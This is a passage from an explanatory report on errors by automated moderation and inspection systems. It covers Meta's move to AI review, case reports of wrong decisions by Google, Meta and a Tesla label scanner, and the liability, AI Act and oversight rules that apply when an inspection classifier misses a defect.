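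The last two totals aren't directly comparable. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), retelling the Guardian's report, attributes all 657 incidents to Meta. Infobae, citing the website Tech Times, says the figure covers all platforms, with 514 incidents on Meta's. The lower figure is still nearly five times the monthly rate for 2025.

Some of the increase may be due to better reporting. The group collects cases through an online form, and more people may have learned of it after the Guardian published its findings in December 2025. The count had also more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, before Meta switched to language models.

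The incidents that Repro Uncensored lists have many possible causes besides classifier mistakes. The list includes accounts that X suspended, an account that a hacker took over, and more than 120 accounts that went down or faced restrictions during a crackdown in Türkiye. According to Arab48, Meta said most of its account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

Such counts can still show which kinds of users have accounts that a platform should test more carefully, and which cases an outside body should examine. They can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar accounts had no trouble or how many affected users never contacted the group.

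Figures reported by Infobae give some indication of how hard it is to reach a person. Only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal had a documented reply, and it's unclear whether a person wrote any of those replies. In June, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, called for human review of difficult appeals. Unanswered appeals are an older problem, however. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) says that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals on behalf of users whose cases dated from 2021 to 2025, and that nearly half got no response.

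Meta's automated systems also restricted several political accounts in autumn 2026, though not all of these cases involved the models that replaced reviewers. When Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity and then pointed to its network security systems. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) also describes a filing to Brazil's electoral court on how Meta would treat presidential candidates equally. In the filing, Meta offered human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on a campaign's advertising account, where a mistake could affect an election, even though it was moving to automation.

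### Harm to reviewers

Human review can also harm reviewers. Former moderators who worked for Meta's contractors in Kenya have sued the company. Știrile ProTV reports that they described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems after viewing extremely graphic and violent images for $1.50 an hour. These claims come from legal disputes and don't show how common such harm is, but they are a strong reason to consider reviewers' health as well as their accuracy when deciding what to automate.

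Meta similarly argues for its new systems by citing "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as an example of work better suited to technology (RTÉ, *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*). If software can recognise another copy of a violent video, there is little reason to make a person watch it again.

Automation reduces the total amount of graphic material that people see, but it can increase the amount each remaining reviewer sees. Suppose that one in 20 of the example platform's 947,500 daily flags shows graphic violence. Split evenly, that is about 42 graphic posts a day for each of its 1,130 reviewers. If models handle nine-tenths of these posts, six specialists working at the same speed could review the remaining 4,700 or so. Each specialist would then see nearly 800 graphic posts a day and little else. If the platform instead kept all 1,130 reviewers and split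 the remaining posts among them, each would see about four a day.

People would still be exposed to some graphic posts, because they need to label them to train the models and check samples of the models' decisions. Better pay, shorter shifts and psychological support could also make the work less harmful without removing human review. Many contractors will lose this work to automation. heise online reports that the first job cuts will mainly affect contract companies whose agreements Meta doesn't renew.

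## Case reports of wrong decisions

Case reports can show how an individual decision went wrong when a journalist, a review body or a manufacturer works out what the software decided, what a person then looked at and why nobody corrected the mistake sooner. Statistics on millions of decisions can't show this. Case reports don't show how often failures happen, because people mostly investigate cases that did serious harm or drew attention.

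### Medical photographs on a father's phone

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed a swelling in his toddler's groin to track it. When his wife called their health care provider that night, a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone automatically backed up the photos to Google. Two days later, Google disabled his account for "harmful content", according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), where he is identified only as Mark.

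Google uses hash matching, which finds copies of known abuse images, and a classifier, developed in 2018, that looks for new ones. Hash matching could not have caused this mistake, because these photographs were new. The classifier can lead police to children they don't yet know are in danger, but it can also raise false alarms about family photographs.

After the classifier flagged the pictures, a Google moderator would have checked whether they met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google then locks the account, searches it for similar material and reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The reporter saw Mark's photographs and found the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit. Their purpose was medical, but the images may not have made that obvious. A careful moderator could therefore have made this mistake without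 automation bias, and a second moderator looking at the same images might have agreed.

Mark supplied the missing information about the infection on Google's appeal form. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason. San Francisco police had meanwhile obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but he couldn't reach Mark, whose email address and phone number had stopped working when Google shut down his account. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. He sent Google the police report, but Google again refused to restore the account.

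The day after Google disabled Mark's account, the same thing happened to a father in Houston who had taken pictures at a paediatrician's request. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the doctor. Google didn't restore his account either, although its staff could have checked those messages just as easily.

Google's head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, gave two reasons for the decision about Mark. Reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and a search of his account had turned up an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The first reason is weak because Mark had noticed swelling and pain, not a rash. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it probably showed a family moment one morning.

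The video is also weak evidence because of how Google found it. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, Google employees looked through his entire collection of family photographs. A search that large can easily turn up something that seems to confirm a mistaken flag. If an innocent collection holds 20,000 pictures and videos, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of looking suspicious to a stranger, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

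Google stands by both decisions. A platform's rules can be stricter than criminal law, but Google had reported the two men on suspicion of a crime, and Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies such cases, agreed with the police that medical images don't qualify as one. The national centre counted both sons among the "over 4,260 potential new child victims" it reported for 2021, so that total included at least two false alarms. Nobody can tell from it how many more there were.

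### A cartoon in the wrong image bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. The cartoon imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's software removed it in January 2022.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that a reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, and the software then removed identical copies. The matching worked correctly, since the user's image was the one in the bank. Meta can also set a bank to scan existing posts, which is presumably how the software removed an old comment that had only three views.

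Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, but also attributed the mistake to a single reviewer. The decision doesn't explain how both can be true. Either two people made the same mistake or the requirement wasn't enforced.

Of 215 appeals over the cartoon, 210 succeeded, so the reviewers who handled them made the wrong decision about 2.3% of the time. If two independent reviewers each had that chance of error, both would be wrong in about one case in 1,850. That could still happen fairly often in a system that stores a very large number of images. But the two reviewers may have shared a misunderstanding, in which case requiring both to agree would have helped much less.

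The user whose case reached the Board was one of the five who lost. The software had removed the cartoon under the rule on dangerous organisations, but the reviewer decided that it broke the rule on violence and incitement instead. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong. The change of rule could have been a useful warning, because someone at Meta had looked at the image and not upheld the reason it was in the bank.

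Each of the 210 successful appeals restored one user's post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time it removed the user's comment. A month later, when the Board asked about the case, Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told anyone who could remove it.

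Meta eventually reversed all the removals and the penalties that came with them, but it would not let the Board publish the number of removals. If Facebook users appealed about 3% of removals, as YouTube uploaders did in 2020, the 215 appeals would correspond to roughly 7,000 removals. The actual appeal rate could be quite different.

The Board asked Meta to recheck banked images when many appeals succeed. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, Meta said it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals until someone has reviewed it again. If five successes were enough, the first five or six appeals about the cartoon would normally have triggered it. But a scan of old posts can remove thousands of copies before anyone appeals, so Meta would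 also have to restore the posts it had already taken down. The feature can't help with images whose owners don't appeal.

Meta declined to publish an error rate for each bank's content policy. It argued that figures for individual banks could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. In this case, appeals corrected most of the removals that users contested but left the source of the error in place. A published error rate for the bank might have drawn attention to that source.

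### Threats that Meta reviewed too late

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) is mainly about missed violations, whereas both of the previous cases began with false alarms. In 2025, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, then asked the Board whether that was right. The Board agreed with the ban because it considered two posts showing a bullseye over a journalist's face to be credible threats to shoot her. However, Meta had not reviewed either post promptly.

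The journalist got a response only by complaining to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaints twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed a different post, which contained a sexual insult, and gave the account a strike, a formal mark against it. Meta identified the threats and disabled the account only after the second escalation. The Board was concerned that someone without such contacts would have had no way to get help.

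Meta had quickly removed other posts from the same account, including one with an anti-gay slur and one showing an apparent sex act. The Board doesn't explain why the threats stayed up. A listed slur or a sexual image may be easier for software to detect than the meaning of a bullseye over someone's face. But the ruling doesn't show whether a classifier scored the threats low, whether anyone reported them through the app, or whether they waited in a queue.

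The account had also received ten temporary restrictions for earlier violations, seven of them lasting 30 days. These only blocked live video, so the owner could keep posting pictures. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board wanted penalties between a ban on live video and the permanent loss of an account, such as a period in which the owner can read but not post. It also thought slow enforcement had been unfair to the owner, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner.

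More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board comments on the case, most of them about losing their own accounts. Many said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation although they had never posted anything of the kind. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban. People also described appeals that Meta rejected within moments. In a comment on the Board's page for the case, one user complained that Meta had given him no reference number, without which he thought no one outside the company could trace the decision.

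Nobody has verified these comments, and people with a grievance were more likely to write. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, and considers many of these bans entirely legitimate and many others inexplicable. Even if every comment were accurate, we could infer almost nothing about the error rate among billions of bans from 750 wrongful ones. The comment period also closed in February 2026, a month before Meta announced that it would rely less on outside reviewers, so the comments aren't evidence about that change.

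Similar complaints have continued since. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post relaying Canadian news reports, describes a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September 2026. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed, and afterwards she could reach only chatbots. Meta never told her which rule the account had broken, so we can't tell from her story whether the ban was wrong, but she had no practical way to contest it.

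### What the Board wants from an appeal

The ruling sets out principles for Meta and other platforms. Users should be able to explain in writing why a ban is wrong, and to see the company's reasons even after losing access to the account. Platforms should tell them what part automation played. The Board says an appeal isn't effective if the platform reruns the same information through the same automated process. It wants platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially when a single violation can end an account.

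If a platform sent people only the uncertain bans, they would not see the software's confident mistakes. In the earlier cost calculation, where a wrongful rejection cost 1, a perfect reviewer was worth using up to a probability of 80%. If a wrongful ban costs 50, that limit rises to 99.6%. A platform that took the loss of an account seriously would therefore send people many cases that look almost certain.

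The Google cases show that human review of an appeal may not be enough. The reviewer also needs to consider the user's explanation and be willing to examine supporting evidence, such as a doctor's message. The choice of reviewer matters too. SMEX, a digital rights group working in Lebanon and the surrounding region, notes that the Board recommended in October 2025 that reviewers should not decide appeals against their own decisions. A new reviewer is more likely to notice a careless mistake, but not one caused by missing context.

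In June 2026, WMAR's *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook* reported that Meta had not yet formally responded to the ruling. The company normally has 60 days to answer the Board's recommendations. But this was a pilot case, and the Board issued guiding principles instead of formal recommendations, so it's unclear whether the deadline applied. McConnell gives Meta some credit for launching an AI assistant earlier that year that can explain why Meta removed a post and help users follow an appeal.

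The Oversight Board said it expected to make formal recommendations in later cases about accounts. In December, its *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced one such case, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name.

### Cars that left the factory without a label

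Manufacturers occasionally describe an inspection failure when they recall a product. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026), Tesla explained to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, how some Model Y cars left the factory without the certification label that American law requires. The label includes weight limits.

On 17 April 2026, Tesla found a car with no label during a routine internal audit at its factory in Fremont, California. It then discovered that the "automated vision-scanning tool" that was supposed to check for the label was "performing inconsistently". Tesla recalled 14,575 cars built between November 2024 and April 2026 at its factories in California and Texas, and estimated that 45% of them, or about 6,600, had no label. The main risk was that owners who didn't know a car's load limits might overload it. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims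 related to the missing labels.

At least two things had gone wrong. Some step in production had failed to attach the labels, and the scanner had failed to detect that they were missing. The filing doesn't explain the first failure (the field for the cause is blank) or describe what workers had been checking by hand before the audit.

Tesla fixed the scanner in Fremont on the day of the discovery and added manual checks there. In Texas, manual checks began on 21 April, but the scanner wasn't working properly until 7 May. The recall covers no cars built after 21 April, so Tesla evidently trusted the manual checks in Texas during the 16 days before the repair. This was a good use of human inspection, because checking whether a label is present is much easier than finding a hairline crack among thousands of good joints.

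Regular tests could have revealed the fault earlier. If the scanner overlooked half of all missing labels, one test using a car without a label would have had a 50% chance of exposing the fault, and five tests would have had a 97% chance. Because a scanner that fails intermittently can pass a single test by luck, it needs repeated tests.

The filing doesn't state whether the scanner used a trained classifier or fixed rules, and either could check for a label. The filing therefore documents a failure of automated inspection, but not necessarily of AI.

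Outsiders would have difficulty finding a confirmed case of an AI inspection error. A recall notice has to identify the affected products and the danger, but the maker may describe a cracked part without mentioning the camera that passed it. Engineers looking for the cause may concentrate on the machine that cracked the part rather than the inspection that missed it. A factory that finds its missed defects before shipping has no recall to announce, and buyers never see the good parts it wrongly rejects. Companies may also worry that admitting to a faulty check will make them look careless in court. By contrast, someone whose platform account is disabled learns of the ban immediately and can tell a newspaper.

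### Where someone could have stopped each mistake

| Case | First known mistake | What allowed it to continue | What led to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical photographs | A classifier flagged innocent pictures and a reviewer agreed | Google rejected both fathers' explanations | Police cleared the men, but Google did not restore their accounts |
| Police cartoon | A reviewer put the image in the wrong bank | Nobody at Meta acted on the alert | The Oversight Board selected the case |
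| Threats to a journalist | Meta did not review two posts promptly | The first escalation led to the removal of only a different post | The journalist complained again through people she knew |
| Missing car labels | Labels were absent and a scanner overlooked this | No other check caught it for up to 17 months | Tesla carried out a routine audit |

The missing labels are the clearest case of machine error. The software also got the medical photographs wrong, but the reviewer made the same mistake, and Google's refusal to reconsider caused the lasting damage. In the cartoon case, the software only repeated a human error. A classifier may have missed the threats to the journalist, but it is better documented that the ordinary reporting system gave her no effective way to reach a reviewer.

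One more reviewer would have affected these cases differently. It would probably have kept the cartoon out of the bank, since almost everyone who saw it on appeal recognised that it was allowed. It might not have saved Mark's account unless the reviewer also read his explanation. It would not have helped the journalist while her case was outside the review queue. In Tesla's factories, a quick look at the right part of the car would have been enough.

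The audit exposed the missing labels without relying on a customer complaint. In the three platform cases, any correction came only after the people affected had spent time contesting the decision or looking for someone who would listen. A platform could reduce that burden by regularly auditing a random sample of its account bans, as long as the auditors could ask account owners for context that the posts don't contain.

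## Who is liable when a defective product passes inspection

Suppose a parts maker casts a brake caliper with a crack in it. A classifier on the inspection line scores a photograph of the part below its defect threshold, so the part passes, and a carmaker fits it to a car. Two years later the caliper breaks, and the driver is seriously injured in the crash. The other parties involved are the integrator that installed the cameras and software on the line, the vendor that developed the classifier, and the operator who checks flagged parts.

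The driver can usually claim legally from the two makers, however carefully they inspected the caliper. Care matters much more when the companies argue over who should bear the loss and when someone decides whether to blame the operator.

### What the driver has to prove

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier products, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Both directives impose strict liability, which means that makers have to pay for the harm their defective products cause even if they weren't careless.

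Under the new Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. People expect brakes not to crack in normal driving, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that its inspection system catches 99.9% of cracks. The driver can claim from the carmaker, because the car was defective, and from the parts maker, because its component made the car defective. Either may have to pay the full amount. No contract can limit the driver's claim.

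The claim covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property. It doesn't cover the car itself, because the Directive excludes damage a component does to the product it's part of.

The driver has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which may be hard when the caliper is in pieces and the makers hold the records. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the makers to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the photograph of the caliper, its score, the threshold in use that day and any decision by an operator. A company may also have to compile new documents from its data, but the court has to keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

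The court presumes that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose the evidence or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The Directive's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, and a caliper that snaps during gentle braking seems comparable. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the driver only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

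A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This would help the driver if a bad batch of metal had weakened every caliper, but it would help less if a single caliper had cracked at random.

### What a pass verdict is worth in court

A maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The inspection record therefore matters even under strict liability, because it helps show when a defect such as a crack appeared. An inspection photograph showing the crack would defeat this defence, while a clear one showing sound metal would support it.

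The classifier's verdict alone is weaker evidence, and its value depends on recall. Suppose a metallurgist considers it twice as likely that the crack dates from the factory as that it formed on the road. The classifier passes 98% of sound parts. If it misses 10% of cracks like this one, the pass verdict changes the odds of a factory crack from 2 to 1 to

2 × 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.2 to 1,

which is a probability of 17%. If it misses 60% of such cracks, the odds are about 1.2 to 1, or 55%. The same verdict would therefore support the maker's defence in the first case but not be enough in the second. Judges don't usually calculate like this, but a parts maker that has never measured its miss rate for hairline cracks will struggle to show that a pass means much.

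Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. The standard is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, not what the factory knew or what its classifier could detect. The defence therefore fails if an X-ray would have shown a crack that the classifier missed.

The parts maker can also avoid liability if the defect came from the carmaker's design or instructions, for example if the carmaker specified walls too thin for the load. But neither maker can reduce the driver's compensation by showing that the software vendor was also at fault. Only fault on the driver's side can reduce it, such as ignoring a brake warning for weeks.

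### The American rule

American product liability law varies by state, but most states also hold makers strictly liable for manufacturing defects. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, defines such a defect as a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A cracked caliper departs from its design, so the driver doesn't need to show that the inspection was poor.

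As in Europe, inspection records can help show whether the crack was there when the part left the factory. They matter more if the driver claims negligence, as a few states require. A jury might consider whether a reasonable maker would have retested the classifier after changing the lights, or given an operator more than ten seconds to judge each flag.

Records can be most damaging when the driver asks for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the maker. States generally require something like a conscious disregard for safety. One missed crack wouldn't show this, but an email might if it records that managers knew the classifier had started to miss one crack in ten and decided to keep shipping.

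In 1981, a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford in a case about the Pinto. Evidence showed that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and put off inexpensive fixes to save money. That case concerned a design, but a jury could draw the same conclusion from the documents of a factory that sets its inspection threshold by weighing scrapped parts against injured drivers. Every threshold implies such a trade-off, so the calculation isn't improper in itself, but the factory needs to be able to defend the cost it assigned to an injury.

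The risk of creating such documents may discourage companies from measuring their misses. American federal courts reduce part of this risk by generally barring plaintiffs from using improvements made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. The parts maker could retrain its classifier after the crash without the driver presenting this as an admission, but test results from before the crash have no such protection.

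### Claims against the software vendor

The new Directive treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product and its developers as manufacturers. This doesn't make the classifier's vendor liable for the caliper, because a component has to be integrated into the product or connected to it, and the classifier stayed in the factory. Software in the car's brake controller would qualify as a component.

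The driver could instead argue that the classifier is itself a defective product. When the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must consider any failure to do so. A crack detector has a similar purpose, and the driver doesn't need to have bought it to claim. The vendor could reply that nobody can expect a classifier to catch every crack, and that it told the factory what error rate to expect. No court has yet ruled on this under the new Directive. The driver has little reason to try the argument unless both makers are bankrupt.

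The driver's remaining claim is usually negligence, which requires showing that the vendor was careless, for example by keeping quiet about an update that lowered the system's recall. Many US courts follow a rule in the older Restatement (Second) of Torts under which a company can be liable for carelessly performing a service that it should recognise as necessary to protect other people. The rule applies if the carelessness increased the danger, if the company had taken over the maker's duty to the public, or if the harm occurred because someone relied on the check. It fits a firm that inspects parts for the maker better than one that only licenses software.

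In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims about AI easier. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still depend on each country's own law.

### When EU law requires human oversight

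The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates how companies build and use AI systems but does not cover who compensates an injured driver. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and even a classifier that checks brakes for cracks often won't count as one.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains when AI in products counts as high-risk. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. The product must also be of a kind that an outside body has to assess before sale. It still meets this condition if the maker can avoid the outside assessment by following official standards.

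Under the draft, a safety component is part of the product. A classifier above a production line is not part of the brake caliper or the car, so it probably isn't a safety component. The draft also excludes quality control of aspects unrelated to safety, but that exclusion wouldn't cover checking brakes for cracks.

If the classifier is part of an inspection machine, one could still argue that it is a safety component of that machine. The listed laws cover machinery, a component can qualify if its failure endangers people, and the draft counts false negatives, such as a missed crack, as failures. However, the draft links the danger to the product that contains the AI, which here is the machine rather than the brake. Also, few inspection machines are likely to need outside assessment.

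The draft's examples of safety components include a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area. An inspection cell could therefore contain a high-risk AI system that protects the operator and a classifier that isn't high-risk, even though it protects thousands of drivers.

These guidelines may change, since the Commission published them in May as a draft (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026). Even the final version won't bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026).

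The Act also lists certain uses as high-risk, including monitoring and evaluating workers. If the parts maker used its inspection software to rank operators by how often they overruled the classifier, that use could be high-risk even if inspecting parts for cracks isn't.

Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If these rules applied to the caliper line, the operator would need to know which cracks the classifier tends to miss and have the authority to stop the line.

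Awareness may not be enough, since the students in the robot experiment seemed to miss more defects without searching any less. Article 14 also covers relying too much on a system but not relying on it too little, as the Siemens workers did when they saw only a score. It sets no limit on how many defects the person and the system together may miss.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

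Even then, Article 14 may not apply directly to factory machines. The Act puts some products, including vehicles, in a separate group to which only a few of its articles apply, and Article 14 isn't one of them. In May, before the amendments were final, Tech Jacks Solutions relayed an unconfirmed report that machinery would move into this group. If it did, the main rules for AI in machines would come from the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. That regulation mainly protects people who work with or near a machine, and it sets no standard for how many cracked calipers an inspection machine may pass.

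### Draft rules for medicine factories

The most specific European text on testing inspection AI covers medicines. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft from an international group of medicine inspectorates and the European Medicines Agency, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's manufacturing guidelines. It applies to trained models that directly affect patient safety or product quality. These models must not change during use and must always give the same output for the same input, so the draft rules out language models for critical decisions.

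An expert in the process has to set the acceptance criteria before the test. As in the Knapp test, the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory first has to measure how well its inspectors perform. The factory may also set separate criteria for each type and severity of defect, but this requires a larger test. For example, showing that the miss rate is below 1% for each of five defect types would take about 300 examples of each, or 1,500 in total, with no misses.

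Developers can't use the test data in training, and staff who have seen it normally shouldn't help train the model. A factory may collect the test data after training or set aside part of its existing data beforehand. Setting data aside at random wasn't enough on the Siemens board line, where the flags changed over time. The draft's separate requirement to monitor incoming data for drift might have revealed that change.

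The system should also log its confidence and, where appropriate, which features led to a decision, for example with a heatmap. If confidence is very low, the factory should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a verdict.

The draft's most useful rule for human oversight applies when a factory tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision. The factory must then define the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's performance as it would for any manual process. For critical work, this may mean checking every output. A parts maker that followed the same rule for calipers would have to find out how often the final inspector clears a cracked part, rather than simply point to the inspector.

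Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation closed in October 2025, and IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, reported in August that no final version had replaced the draft. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reconsidering the ban on generative AI in critical uses and has scheduled a workshop on the guidelines for this summer. The European Pharmaceutical Review expected the final text in 2026 but warned that the date could slip.

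### How contracts divide the loss

A maker that has compensated the driver can seek a contribution from the other maker. The parts maker will usually need to rely on a contract to recover money from the integrator or the software vendor.

Suppose the integrator promised that the system would catch at least 99% of cracked calipers, and the parts maker signed off after it caught all 100 in the acceptance test. A system that catches only 97% would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. A single crack missed later doesn't show that the integrator broke its promise, because a system that catches 99% should still miss about one in 100.

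To show that the system's recall had fallen below 99%, the parts maker would need to know how many cracked calipers the system had examined and how many it had missed. Its ordinary records don't contain these numbers. A promise to run known cracked parts through the system every week, and to stop the line if it misses one, would be easier to enforce.

Contracts often make a warranty conditional on keeping the product, camera and lighting as they were during the test. If the parts maker replaced a lamp after the test, the vendor can blame the new lamp for a missed defect. The integrator and the vendor can also blame each other. Fixing the glare at Silverline, for example, involved the lights, the lens and the model, and in another factory a different company might be responsible for each.

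Liability caps can matter more than any of these arguments. Suppose the crash leads to €2 million in compensation and a €6 million recall, all of which the parts maker has to pay. The integrator's contract caps its liability at its price of €400,000, and the vendor's contract with the integrator has a cap of €60,000, one year's licence fee. Even if both claims succeed in full, the loss falls mostly on the parts maker:

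| Company | Final loss | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parts maker | €7,600,000 | 95% |
| Integrator | €340,000 | 4.25% |
| Software vendor | €60,000 | 0.75% |

Liability caps like this are common in software contracts. A vendor can reasonably argue that a €60,000 fee doesn't pay for insurance on every car. But the cap leaves the company that knows most about the classifier with little to lose when the classifier misses a crack. The parts maker could negotiate a higher cap, probably for a higher price, or buy its own insurance.

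The new Directive specifically allows small software companies to agree that a manufacturer won't recover compensation from them. That provision covers only software built into the product, such as the brake controller's, so the classifier's vendor would have to rely on its ordinary contract terms.

Those terms may include a statement that the software only assists inspectors and that the factory's staff make the final decision. This protects the vendor if the factory makes a claim. It also makes the operator look like the person who should have rejected the caliper.

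### The operator who cleared the part

Now suppose the classifier did flag the crack, and the operator cleared it. The driver's claim against the makers stays the same. The driver could try to sue the operator for negligence, but the employer is normally liable for employees' mistakes at work, and it has more money. Operators are more likely to face discipline, dismissal or public blame.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often put too much of the blame for an automated system's failure on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

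One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water. But a valve had jammed open, managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters, and the control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

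Elish's point about certification applies closely to factories. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. An acceptance test that covers only the classifier has the same effect. If the classifier flags a crack and the part still passes inspection, the classifier has met its specification and only the operator can be at fault.

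The operator's working conditions may explain the mistake. If nearly all the flags at the caliper station are false alarms, as on the Siemens board line, an operator who wrongly clears one real crack in ten is doing about as well as the Siemens workers who saw only a score. Blaming the mistake on carelessness would draw attention away from the managers who chose the threshold, the pace and the number of staff.

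Elish's argument relies on a few famous accidents, which can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly, and she describes a counterexample herself. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and both the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to take the blame right after a sudden, highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 problem emerged slowly, and investigators had months to find the cause. A crack found two years after inspection may be more like the Therac-25 case than a plane crash.

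An experiment with hypothetical car crashes also only partly supports her. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame when a human and a machine shared control. If only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both did, people put less blame on the machine. The operator might therefore be most exposed to unfair blame if the classifier had underrated the crack and the operator had then missed it too.

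Elish also writes about perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and the person blamed may not be the party that is legally liable. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her correctly, and its automatic braking was switched off. Uber soon settled with her family, and prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The safety driver, who may have been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Strict liability similarly makes the caliper's makers pay the injured driver, but it doesn't stop them from dismissing the operator.

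Some operators are careless, and Elish accepts that it's reasonable to hold people accountable. To judge an operator fairly, the parts maker needs to know how others perform under the same conditions. It can find out by adding calipers it knows are cracked to everyone's queue. If nearly everyone misses about 10% of them, the job needs to change, but if one operator misses 40%, that person may need training or different work.

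The test also has to be large enough. An operator whose true miss rate is 10% has about a 13% chance of missing at least four of 20 cracked calipers. An employer that disciplined people for four or more misses would punish about one in eight operators who were no worse than their colleagues.

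## Who answers for a wrong moderation decision

A platform rarely has to pay just because it got a moderation decision wrong. The law mainly regulates how platforms make decisions and respond to complaints. Moderation has no rule comparable to the one that lets a driver injured by a cracked brake caliper claim from its makers without proving that anyone was careless.

Wrong moderation decisions harm both people whose accounts or posts are removed by mistake and people hurt by posts that should have been removed. For example, a classifier might wrongly ban the account through which a photographer finds most of her customers, or miss intimate pictures of a man that his former partner posted. The photographer has a contract with the platform, but the man may not even have an account. He can sue his former partner, but a lawsuit won't get the pictures offline quickly, so he needs the platform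 to remove them.

### Reports, reasons and complaints in the EU

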